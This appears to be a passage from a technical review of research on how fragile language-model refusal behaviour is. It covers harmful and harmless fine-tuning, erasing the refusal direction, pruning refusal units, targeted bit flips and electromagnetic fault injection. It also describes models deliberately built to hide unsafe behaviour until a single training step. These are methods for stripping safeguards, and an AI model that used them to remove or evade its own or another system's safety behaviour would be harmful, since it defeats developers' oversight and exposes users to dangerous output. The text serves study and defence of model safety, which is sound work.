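Another possibility, which the experiment can't rule out, is that training changes the activations that the frozen weights multiply. Suppose a frozen weight of 2 receives an activation of 3 and contributes 6 to the refusal signal. If training changes an earlier, unfrozen weight so that the activation drops to 0, the contribution also drops to 0, although the frozen weight is still 2. Under either explanation, freezing the weights that refusal currently uses isn't enough to preserve it.

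### What fine-tuning damages besides refusal

Halloran compared fine-tuning with erasing the refusal direction in six models of 4 to 14 billion weights, three ordinary chat models and three trained to reason at length before answering. The fine-tuning was low-rank and used mostly harmless examples with a few harmful ones mixed in. Fine-tuning removed more refusals in three of the models, and erasing the direction removed more in the other three. In Llama 3.1, the refusal rate fell from 98.4% to 24.9% with fine-tuning and to 9.9% with the direction erased. In the reasoning version of Qwen3, fine-tuning lowered it from 81.2% to 34.8%, while erasing the direction lowered it only to 70.6%.

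Low-rank training can remove refusal quite well when some of the examples are meant to remove it, even though it protected the models that Guo and colleagues trained on 100 harmless examples.

The side effects differed much more than the refusal rates. Scores on seven tests of ordinary ability fell by an average of 13.4% after fine-tuning and 2.2% after erasing the direction. Llama 3.1's score for following precise instructions fell from 79.9% to 30.9% after fine-tuning but did not fall after erasing the direction. The share of summaries with factual errors rose by an average of 41 percentage points after fine-tuning and fell by about two points after erasing the direction.

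Fine-tuned models also weren't consistently more useful to an attacker. On a test of help with cyberattacks, three of the six fine-tuned models scored lower than the original models, even though the originals refused more often.

Halloran concludes that erasing the direction produces more dangerous models than fine-tuning does. That is well supported for these six models, but it's less clear that fine-tuning in general reduces ability so much. The comparison has no models fine-tuned on only the harmless part of the data, so some of the lost ability may come from that data or from the length of the training, rather than from removing refusal.

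Longer training on a narrow task can also cause broad misalignment, which is a different change from a loss of refusal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that this misalignment emerged late in training, after the models had learned most of the task. In some cases, stopping at 75 to 87% of the progress on the task kept the model aligned. Whether a set of examples is safe to train on can therefore depend on the number of training steps.

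### One step on harmless data

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, deliberately built models that refused harmful requests and passed the usual safety tests, but answered many of those requests after a single training step on harmless examples. They did this to prove that testing a model's answers can't show how it will behave after its next update.

Their theorem shows that, under mild technical conditions, a model can avoid every forbidden answer and still give one after a single training step. This holds for any set of forbidden answers and any set of training examples, however innocent. Testing only the model's answers can't rule this out, even with unlimited questions, because a model that would stay safe after the step can give exactly the same answers beforehand as one that wouldn't.

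A model with two weights shows how this is possible. Let its output be $y = w_2 w_1 x$. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ the output always equals the input, and the same is true with $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Nobody could tell the two versions apart by their outputs. But a small training step on an input $x$ changes the output for that input by approximately

$$\Delta y \approx -\eta\, L'(y)\, x^2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

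where $L'(y)$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output, and is the same for both. The sum in brackets is 2 for the first version and 100.01 for the second, so the same step moves the second version about 50 times as far. In a large network, the weights can be rearranged in many more ways without altering any answer, and the proof uses this freedom to control the direction of the change as well as its size.

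A second theorem states that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare weights. Bakman and colleagues tested this with meaningless sequences that a Llama 3.2 model was meant to produce only after the step. When they raised the rank of the trained matrices from 2 to 16, the number of sequences the model could hide grew roughly in proportion to the rank.

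The theorem needs only one training example, but the experiments used 32 in the single training step. The table shows the share of safe answers to one set of harmful requests.

| Model (billions of weights) | Before the step | Same 32 examples | Other examples from the same collection | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3), ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3), built to fail | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 92.3% |
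| Mistral (7), ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral (7), built to fail | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 85.3% |

On two other sets of requests, the models built to fail still answered safely about half the time after the step. Mathematics problems, which least resembled the examples the researchers had planned for, triggered much less of the hidden behavior.

The ordinary models hardly changed, so these results give no reason to think that one harmless fine-tuning step removes a normal model's safety behavior. The researchers don't claim that standard training produces such fragility. The worry is that a supplier could build it in on purpose and pass the model on to companies that will fine-tune it. The trained models also didn't match the behavior of safe ones exactly, as the theorem's models do, so a thorough enough test might expose them. A company can also apply its planned update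 to a copy and test that, although the result applies only to that update.

### One example can restore refusal

Restoring refusal can take as little fine-tuning as removing it. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took models that had stopped refusing after training on harmful examples and trained them on one harmful request paired with a refusal. The table gives attack success for models whose earlier training used 100 harmful examples.

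| Model (billions of weights) | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral (7) | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The rates for Mistral and Qwen2.5 returned to slightly below their original levels but remained above zero. Recovery worked equally well after 1,000 harmful examples, and the models' scores on skills learned in the meantime, such as writing database queries, changed by less than a point.

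The researchers selected the one example from 256 candidates and trained on it ten times. A general refusal worked better than one about a specific harm. In a Llama 2 model, general refusals reduced the attack success rate from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%, while a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%.

The change was also close to low-rank. For each weight matrix, the gradient from one safety example can have thousands of independent directions, but the 20 strongest accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared size, depending on the model. Changing the weights along at most 20 directions was enough to restore refusal, though a low-rank edit like this can still change many weights.

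The paper also reports full recovery in GPT-4.1, using ten examples because OpenAI's service required at least that many. This was an easier case because the model had been through harmless fine-tuning, and the success rate of attacks on it had risen only to 12.4%.

Guo and colleagues found that a few examples can also restore refusal. Fine-tuning on ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% in models that had lost refusal after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 harmless ones. They take this as further evidence that the earlier fine-tuning had not erased the models' internal representation of harm.

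A rate of zero isn't always good, because a model that refuses too much would also score zero. Llama 3.1 ended up below its original 1.5%, and tests of database queries or school mathematics wouldn't show whether it had begun to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* includes 350 harmless requests to test for this.

Halloran found that six models with an erased refusal direction all refused more often after training on a large general collection of instructions, even though the examples weren't chosen for safety. One refused more than it had originally. Harmless training weakened refusal in models that still had it but partly restored it in these six, so its effect depends on the model's state as well as the data.

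## Why does safety training leave so small a mark on the model?

Training on ten examples can remove a model's refusals, and training on one can restore them, which suggests that safety training changes the model little. Researchers have proposed four explanations. Safety training may mainly change the first few words of an answer. It may teach only a simple choice between complying and refusing. It may redirect what the model learned in pre-training without deleting any of it. Or the model may tend to return to the behavior it learned in pre-training, which used far more data than safety training.

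### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that a Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases, and a Gemma model began 96.7% with a single phrase. They then tested the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, by starting each answer with a refusal phrase and letting the model continue. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% in Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% in Gemma. In ordinary text, someone who starts by declining usually goes on declining, and a base model has already learned this pattern.

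Safety training could therefore succeed by changing the opening alone. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{first word}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{first word})$$

Suppose the first word of a harmful answer has probability 0.5, and the rest has probability 0.4 once that word is written, so the whole answer has probability 0.2. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely, but if the first word is written anyway, the model continues exactly as before.

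To check whether real models had changed in this way, the researchers compared each chat model with its base version at every position $t$ of a harmful answer:

$$D_t = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and it is zero when the two models make the same predictions. It was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

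Ordinary safety training puts little pressure on a model to change more than the opening of its answers. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. When training rewards the model's own answers instead, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings that training would need to penalize.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that safety training acts most strongly on the opening of a refusal because the gradients are larger there. When training raises the probability $p$ of the next token, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, this factor is 0.99. If it gives the tenth word a probability of 0.95, because the refusal is already under way, the factor is 0.05. Their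 theorem covers the case where later tokens are nearly certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of later tokens rose sharply but only to around 0.5, which leaves a factor of about 0.5. The argument therefore explains why training favors the opening, but not why it would leave the rest of the answer untouched.

If refusal depends on the first few tokens of the answer, a model that is already past them should comply. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the model's predictions most at the start of the answer, and six training steps raised attack success from 1.5% to 87.9%. When the researchers limited how much the predictions for the first few tokens could change, full training on the same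 kind of data raised attack success only to 4.6%.

Training the model to return to a refusal after a harmful start cut the 57.0% to 4.5%. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, so a refusal that extends deep into the answer can still be easy to train away.

Whether safety training has to be shallow is less clear. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the shallowness to the training objective that all the common methods share, under which early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. But *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in a staged order suppressed unsafe words at almost every position. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training, so the objective alone doesn't determine the depth.

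A model whose refusal is shallow can still represent harm after the opening of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that activations separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers went on, provided the researchers read the activations at an inserted marker like the one that opens the assistant's turn.

This evidence is about positions in an answer, so it doesn't show how many weights produce the refusal. It does make it less surprising that so few changes can remove it. A bit flip or an erased direction may only need to alter the first few words, because the model ordinarily continues what it has started.

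### A choice between two responses

A model that can carry out a harmful request must already have the knowledge to do so. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that safety training therefore only has to teach the model when to refuse and a few standard ways to do it. They treat deciding when to refuse as sorting requests into two classes, and expect a few units to be enough for this. Their idea is a narrower version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model learns nearly everything in pre-training and later training selects a style of answering.

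Li and Kim first compared a model's activations for a harmful request alone with its activations for the same request followed by the start of a refusal or a compliant answer. In Llama models with safety training, the activations for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal. In models trained only to follow instructions, they were closer to those for the compliant answer. Li and Kim call this evidence necessary but not sufficient. We would expect it under almost any theory of safety training, since one model is about to refuse and the other is about to comply.

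Their second test removed whole neurons and channels, sorted by their importance for refusal and for ordinary tasks.

| Model (billions of weights) | Units removed | Attack success, with / without system prompt | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7) | None | 3% / 18% | 58.3% |
| Llama 2 (7) | 1.3%, important mainly for refusal | 19% / 84% | 56.9% |
| Llama 2 (7) | 14.8%, important for neither | 6% / 19% | 55.5% |
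| Llama 3 (8) | None | 2% / 29% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 (8) | 1.4%, important mainly for refusal | 80% / 93% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3 (8) | 6.6%, important for neither | 1% / 24% | 60.8% |

The 1.3% figure counts only the units that matter for refusal and little else. Li and Kim classified about 71% of the units in Llama 2 as contributing to both refusal and ordinary tasks, so by their classification refusal uses far more than 1.3% of the model.

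If a few units fully determined whether the model refuses, freezing them during fine-tuning should preserve its refusals. After Li and Kim fine-tuned the Llama 2 model on harmless instructions, 16.1% of its answers to harmful requests received the worst rating, up from 0.3%. Freezing the refusal units and the most important 6% of the shared units reduced this to 7.2%, and freezing all the shared units too reduced it to 4.5%. In Llama 3, fine-tuned on different data and with units frozen only in the first 12 layers, the same two steps lowered the rate from 37.2% to 28.2% and 23.6%.

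Freezing helped more here than it did for Wei and colleagues, whose fine-tuning did far more damage to begin with. But a Llama 2 model with more than 70% of its units frozen still lost some of its safety behavior, so the few refusal units can't be the whole explanation.

### Harmful knowledge left in place

Another possibility is that safety training adds almost nothing new and instead changes how the model uses what it has already learned. Kazemi and colleagues found a neuron that reacted to harmful words before safety training, which fits this idea. The most detailed evidence, however, concerns toxic language rather than refusal.

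Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million weights, to avoid toxic text. DPO trains on pairs of texts, making the preferred text in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its weights hardly changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new weights was above 0.99 throughout the model, including in the neurons that promote toxic words.

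Those neurons still worked but were now less active. A feed-forward neuron in this model computes roughly

$$m = \sigma(k \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations it receives, $k$ is its list of input weights, and $\sigma$ lets positive values through and blocks most negative ones. Training left $k$ almost unchanged but shifted $x$ by a small amount $\delta$. If $k \cdot x$ is 0.5 and $k \cdot \delta$ is −0.6, the total drops to −0.1 and the neuron is nearly silent. Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating these neurons.

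Tiny weight changes can have a large combined effect if they all push the same way. Suppose a unit takes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs of size 1, and training changes each weight by 0.001. If every change lowers the sum, it falls by 1. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by only about 0.03. A model can therefore behave very differently after training even though its weights have barely changed.

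Lee and colleagues attributed the reduction in toxicity mainly to a few toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment in GPT-2 and three larger models and found that these neurons accounted for only a small part of the reduction. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their activity after DPO, which reproduced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2, 17% in a Mistral model, and about 3% or less in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

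The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity, and the others increased it. Copying the new activity of all the toxicity-reducing neurons reproduced at least 85% of the reduction in every model.

So even a tiny change to the weights can involve most of the network, which makes it harder to assume that a few units carry safety. But refusal differs from reducing toxicity because it involves a stock opening and a decision to decline, which a less toxic continuation of a sentence doesn't need and which may be easier to concentrate in a few places.

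This explains why a model stays capable after its refusals are gone, but not why the refusals are so easy to remove. A model could keep all its harmful knowledge and still have refusals that were very hard to remove.

### A pull back toward pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, think that the amount of data in each stage of training makes the switch easy to change. Their argument begins with the link between prediction and compression. A good predictor can store text in fewer bits, because a token to which it gives probability $p$ needs about

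$$-\log_2 p$$

bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress that text into a smaller file.

Next, they suppose that one model has to compress several datasets at once: the pre-training text, the safety examples and some new fine-tuning data. The model has limited capacity, so it can't fit each dataset perfectly. It fits a mixture in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size:

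$$p_{\text{mix}} = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Suppose there are a million pre-training texts and a thousand safety texts, all the same length. Using one more bit to compress each pre-training text adds a million bits to the total, while using one more bit for each safety text adds only a thousand. When new data take up capacity, the model loses accuracy on the safety texts, because that keeps the total smallest.

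Under some further assumptions, Ji and colleagues prove that the damage to each dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

$$|D_{\text{pre}}| \times \Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{safety}}| \times \Delta_{\text{safety}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much further the model's predictions move from each dataset. In the example, they move 1,000 times as far from the safety texts as from the pre-training texts. The researchers call this effect elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the weaker spring stretches more.

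The experiments matter more than the theorem, whose weak point is the assumption that the model compresses all the data together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and normally includes none of the pre-training text, so the model can forget that text without raising its training loss. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which the researchers list as its main limitation.

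One experiment tested whether it is easier to undo training than to continue it. The researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the loss may have been lower only because the earlier versions wrote answers that were easier to predict.

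In the other experiment, Gemma and Llama 2 models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, as one would expect if the models were nearing their pre-trained state. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to individual examples and argues that training on those furthest from the safety-trained model's own predictions does the most to return it to its earlier behavior.

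A model could spring back without any special pull from its pre-training data. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that training on new text lowers the probability of whatever the model would otherwise have written. In the simplest version of their theory, the resulting push on a model that answers safely with probability $S$ is

$$F = -S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2$$

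where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities of each possible next token within safe and unsafe answers. A negative value makes the model less safe. The sum of $a_i^2$ is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 0.1 if refusals are spread evenly over ten words. With $S = 0.9$ and unsafe answers spread over ten words, the push is −0.89 in the first case and −0.08 in the second. A model with one stock refusal should therefore lose it much more easily, which connects this theory to the finding about opening words.

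In experiments with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, models trained on more uniform refusals lost their safety faster, even when the later training data were harmless and unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the theory, not as a direct measurement, because they can't compute these forces in a large model.

They also gave models different amounts of safety training and then reversed it until the models were about as safe as before the training. The models that had received more safety training relearned safety faster, which a pull toward pre-training doesn't explain. Some trace of the original training had survived, although it no longer showed in the models' safety scores.

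### Where the explanations conflict

Three of these ideas fit together well. A model could detect harm with features from pre-training, use some of its units to choose how to respond, and express that choice in its first few words. The evidence from toxicity conflicts only with the stronger claim that a few units produce all of the safety behavior.

Elasticity is harder to combine with the other explanations because it applies only to further training. Flipping bits, forcing a neuron and erasing a direction don't train the model on new data, so the relative size of the datasets can't directly explain why they work. At most, it might explain why safety training produced behavior that such small edits could undo.

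This explanation also predicts that models with more safety training should lose more of its effect in later fine-tuning, which other results don't clearly support. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues compared 256 extra safety examples with the larger set of about 10,000. After the same fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, attack success was lower with the larger set, by 26 points in Llama 3.1 and 5 points in Qwen2.5, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. However, the two safety sets may have differed in content as well as size, and Ji and colleagues had reversed the training with unsafe data rather than harmless examples. Huang and colleagues found that models rebounded quickly regardless of how long the first stage of training had lasted.

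*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers another reason harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal. The first steps of training may avoid the directions in weight space that matter for safety, but the curvature of the training objective can bend the path toward them. Under the paper's conditions, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long makes it 16 times as large. This explanation also doesn't depend on a pull toward pre-training.

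### Is refusal a special case?

Much of this evidence isn't specific to refusal. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo and colleagues compared models on harmless data before and after alignment and again found the largest differences in the first few tokens. Ji and colleagues saw the same rebound when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Huang and colleagues saw it in reviews and in models they had trained to be misaligned, which returned to normal after a few training steps on harmless data. Li and Kim taught a Llama base model to follow instructions by training only the 20% of units that had seemed redundant, and it did about as well as a model with every weight trained.

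Some evidence also suggests that refusal is unusually fragile. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compares it with two other skills, answering science questions and recalling news. The researchers trained these skills first, then fine-tuned on the same 100 harmless examples.

| Skill | Model | Original chat model | After training on the skill | After 100 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Llama 3.1 | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
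| Science questions | Qwen2.5 | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News recall | Llama 3.1 | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| News recall | Qwen2.5 | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

These drops are small compared with the collapse of refusal, but in three of the four rows the models already had nearly all of the skill before the extra training, so those rows mostly show how well older knowledge survives. Only Qwen2.5's news recall improved substantially, gaining 7.3 points and then losing 1.5. This one case suggests that some late training lasts better than refusal does.

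The same researchers measured how strongly small weight changes affected the models' answers. The most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After the harmless fine-tuning, peak sensitivity in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. This supports the view that refusal depends on fewer directions, but the science questions again tested knowledge that the models mostly had already.

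Researchers could make a fairer comparison by training a model to decline questions about a harmless topic, such as cooking, with as many examples and as uniform a set of phrases as its safety training used. They could then try to remove both habits by fine-tuning, pruning, erasing directions and flipping bits. The bit-flip and pruning studies measured refusal of harmful requests and general ability, but not a second habit. If the cooking refusals disappeared just as easily, the way developers add behavior late in training would probably explain why safety behavior is so easy to remove. If they were much harder to remove, the difference would have to come from something about harmful requests themselves, or about what models learn about them in pre-training.

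## Why do probability estimates that assume independence fail?

A model with 6.7 billion weights at 16 bits each has about $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ bits. If removing its refusals takes 25 particular bits, it may seem that nobody should ever find them. The number of different sets of 25 is

$$\binom{1.072 \times 10^{11}}{25} \approx \frac{(1.072 \times 10^{11})^{25}}{25!} \approx 4 \times 10^{250}$$

If only one set of bits worked, the probability of drawing it at random would be about $3 \times 10^{-251}$. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is almost irrelevant to the model's security because it assumes that only one set works, that the attacker picks bits at random, that every bit matters equally, and that the effect of one flip doesn't depend on the others. Published experiments contradict all four assumptions.

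Many different sets of bit flips must be able to remove a model's safety behavior. When Coalson and colleagues attacked five models in real memory, they could flip only bits that passed through two weak cells, yet they found a working set for each model. If a model had only one working set of 25 bits, and half of the model's bits were within reach, the chance that all 25 were reachable would be $0.5^{25}$, or about 3 in 100 million.

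But even a huge number of working sets wouldn't make a random draw likely to succeed. If any 25 bits from a pool containing a tenth of the model would work, a random draw would succeed once in $10^{25}$ tries. The estimate fails mainly because attackers don't choose bits at random. Coalson and colleagues chose one bit at a time and could see after each flip whether the model had moved closer to compliance. Similarly, a lock with 25 dials of ten digits each has $10^{25}$ combinations, but 250 tries are enough to open it if each dial clicks at the right digit. A search like Coalson's has at most $25 \times 1.1 \times 10^{11}$, or about $3 \times 10^{12}$, single flips to compare, and theirs skipped most of them.

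The lock is a simplification because bit flips, unlike its dials, affect one another. An attacker may also start with flips that worked on a related model, which makes the choice of flips even less random.

### One flip among 200,000

The remaining assumption, that every bit matters equally, fails partly because some bits change a weight far more than others. It also fails because a weight's influence depends on the activation it multiplies. If a flip changes a weight by $\Delta W$ and the weight multiplies an activation $x$, the output changes by

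$$\Delta y = x\,\Delta W$$

The same error in a weight does 30 times as much damage if the activation it multiplies is 30 times as large. Language models often have outlier channels, which are activation coordinates with values far larger than their neighbors'. In OPT-125M, a small model from 2022, one channel reached about 6 while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

*Rotated Robustness* reports 500 trials, each of which flipped random bits in an intact copy of OPT-125M. It measures the damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 25, about normal for OPT-125M, means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The paper counts a perplexity above 100 as a collapse, which happened in 26 of the 500 trials. In the worst trial, perplexity reached 6,442.

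Each trial flipped roughly 200,000 random bits. (That number is an estimate from the model's dimensions, not a figure from the paper. The affected matrices hold about 85 million eight-bit weights, or 680 million bits, and the experiment flipped three in every 10,000.) The model did not collapse in about 95% of the trials. Yet when the researchers traced some of the collapses, they found single flips that could cause a collapse alone. The traced flips all affected weights that multiply the same outlier channel.

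The collapse rate gives a rough idea of how rare such bits are. Suppose that $k$ bits are fatal on their own and that nothing else causes a collapse. A trial then survives if it misses all of them, which happens with probability

$$(1 - 0.0003)^k = \frac{474}{500}$$

This gives a $k$ of about 180 out of 680 million bits. Multiplying probabilities is reasonable here because the experiment flipped bits independently. The assumption that each collapse came from one fatal bit is less well supported, since the researchers traced only some of the collapses.

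They also ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models at the same rate. About 15.5 million random flips in a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights caused one collapse in 1,000 trials. Almost the same number in a Qwen2.5 model of similar size caused 34 collapses. In each model, the researchers also found a single flip that was enough to cause a collapse, raising perplexity from about 5 to 22,000 in Llama 2 and from about 6 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5. Both flips changed a weight that multiplies the most extreme channel in its layer.

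An average over all the bits would hide these few. But the experiment measured how well the models predicted text, so it can't show how often random flips would make a model answer harmful requests while leaving it coherent.

### Safeguards that fail together

Assuming independence is just as misleading when people multiply the failure rates of several safeguards. Suppose a developer has five, and each misses 1% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, all five miss the same request with probability $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$, or once in ten billion requests. Now suppose that a single event, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, disables all five. The probability that they all fail is then

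$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01^5 \approx 10^{-3}$$

If all five safeguards share a weakness, the probability that they fail together is about 1 in 1,000, ten million times the estimate that assumes independence. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a sixth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the probability about the same.

Testing each safeguard separately would barely reveal the problem, because the shared cause raises each one's failure rate only from 1% to about 1.1%. In general, five safeguards that each fail 1% of the time could all fail together between 0% and 1% of the time. Their individual failure rates don't determine the joint rate, so someone has to test them together or look for what they have in common.

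Refusals on different topics can fail together because they share a refusal direction. A developer might test a model's refusals about weapons, fraud and hate speech separately and treat them as independent protections, but Joad and colleagues found that erasing a single direction can remove most of a model's refusals at once. Asking the same model to review its own answers may add some protection, because a model can still recognize harm after it stops refusing, but the same damage could also affect the review.

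A single hardware fault can also damage many weights at once. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to disturb the memory of small computers of a type used in robots. One pulse, sent while a Llama 3.2 model with a billion weights was loading, wiped out part of a single layer. The intact model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests. The damaged model refused 23 to 35, depending on the state of the computer after a restart, and gave unsafe answers to 32 to 38. Its other answers were vague, evasive, off-topic or garbled. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 47% to 46%.

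If the intact model's failures on different requests were independent, with a probability of 2% each, the chance of at least 65 failures in 100 would be

$$\sum_{j=65}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.02^{\,j}\; 0.98^{\,100-j} \approx 2 \times 10^{-84}$$

The pulse did this with a single change to the model, which affected every later request until someone reloaded the weights, so it didn't have to cause 65 separate failures. Horvath and colleagues point out that a filter running on the same hardware could be vulnerable to the same kind of fault.

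Repeated attempts on one request aren't necessarily independent either. In another experiment, Horvath and colleagues sent pulses while the model was processing a request, which mostly caused temporary faults, and tried each of 100 requests up to 15 or 50 times. If every attempt on every request had the same independent chance of success, a success rate $s$ after 15 attempts would imply a rate after 50 attempts of

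$$1 - (1-s)^{50/15}$$

The table compares this prediction with the results. A request counts as a success if at least one attempt produced an unsafe answer.

| Model and computer | After 15 attempts | Predicted after 50 | Measured after 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Jetson Orin Nano | 39% | 81% | 53% |
| Gemma 3, Jetson AGX Thor | 28% | 67% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2, Jetson Orin Nano | 40% | 82% | 97% |
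| Llama 3.2, Jetson AGX Thor | 15% | 42% | 34% |

Three results fell short of the prediction, as we would expect if some requests were much harder to get answered than others. Early attempts succeed on the easy requests, so later attempts are mostly made on the hard ones. The remaining result was well above the prediction. Differences between requests can't explain that, so the pulses were probably more effective in that longer run.

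### Random changes and chosen changes

It would be equally wrong to conclude from carefully chosen bit flips that random faults often remove a model's safety behavior. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, studied random changes directly by adding noise to all the weights of four Llama, Mistral and Vicuna models with seven or eight billion weights:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, d$$

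Here $\theta$ is the list of original weights and $d$ is a random direction, scaled in each layer to the length of that layer's weights. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the change is a tenth as long as $\theta$. The researchers increased $\alpha$ in small steps and tested the changed models on 80 harmful requests.

All four models kept refusing at their original rate while the random changes were small, then abruptly lost their safety once the changes passed a certain size. The researchers call the stable region a safety basin, and found that it was wider in larger models. The models' general ability declined gradually. The study measured refusal by counting stock phrases, so it could have scored nonsense as compliance, but the models still wrote fluent text after they stopped refusing. Random changes can therefore remove refusal, but in these experiments they had to be large.

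A random change has little effect because there are so many directions it could take. Peng and colleagues use a formula for the average size of the cosine between two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions:

$$\text{average } |\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a random change would typically have to be about 100,000 times as long as a change aimed along one particular direction to move the model equally far along it. The real gap may be smaller, because more than one direction can weaken refusal. But it helps explain how a model can tolerate random noise in every weight and still lose its refusals after a few steps of fine-tuning.

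Slight random changes to a model's weights can even protect it. Peng and colleagues found that such changes made strings added to a request to prevent refusal much less effective. An attacker could respond by designing strings that work on several altered copies of the model.

Deleting weights at random also does more general damage than deleting chosen ones. When Wei and colleagues deleted a random 10% of a Llama 2 model's weights, its average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell below 50% and its safety weakened noticeably. When they chose which weights to delete, they removed nearly all the model's refusals by deleting less than 3% of its weights, and accuracy stayed above 50%. When they deleted the weights that mattered least for refusal, accuracy stayed largely stable and the model became slightly more resistant to attacks.

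However, neither experiment models random bit flips well. Noise and deletion change each weight by about its own size or less, while a single bit flip can make a weight vastly larger.

### What random hardware faults do

Radiation, electrical noise and aging parts sometimes flip bits in memory and processors, even without an attacker. Engineers call these faults soft errors when they don't permanently damage the hardware. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists typical error rates for different kinds of hardware. The last column shows how many flips each rate would cause if it applied to every bit of the 6.7-billion-weight model.

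| Hardware | Share of bits flipped | Flips in $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ bits |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center memory with error correction | $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-11}$ | 0.1 to 1 |
| Memory on the processor chip, normal voltage | $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 10 to 1,000 |
| The same memory at reduced voltage | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
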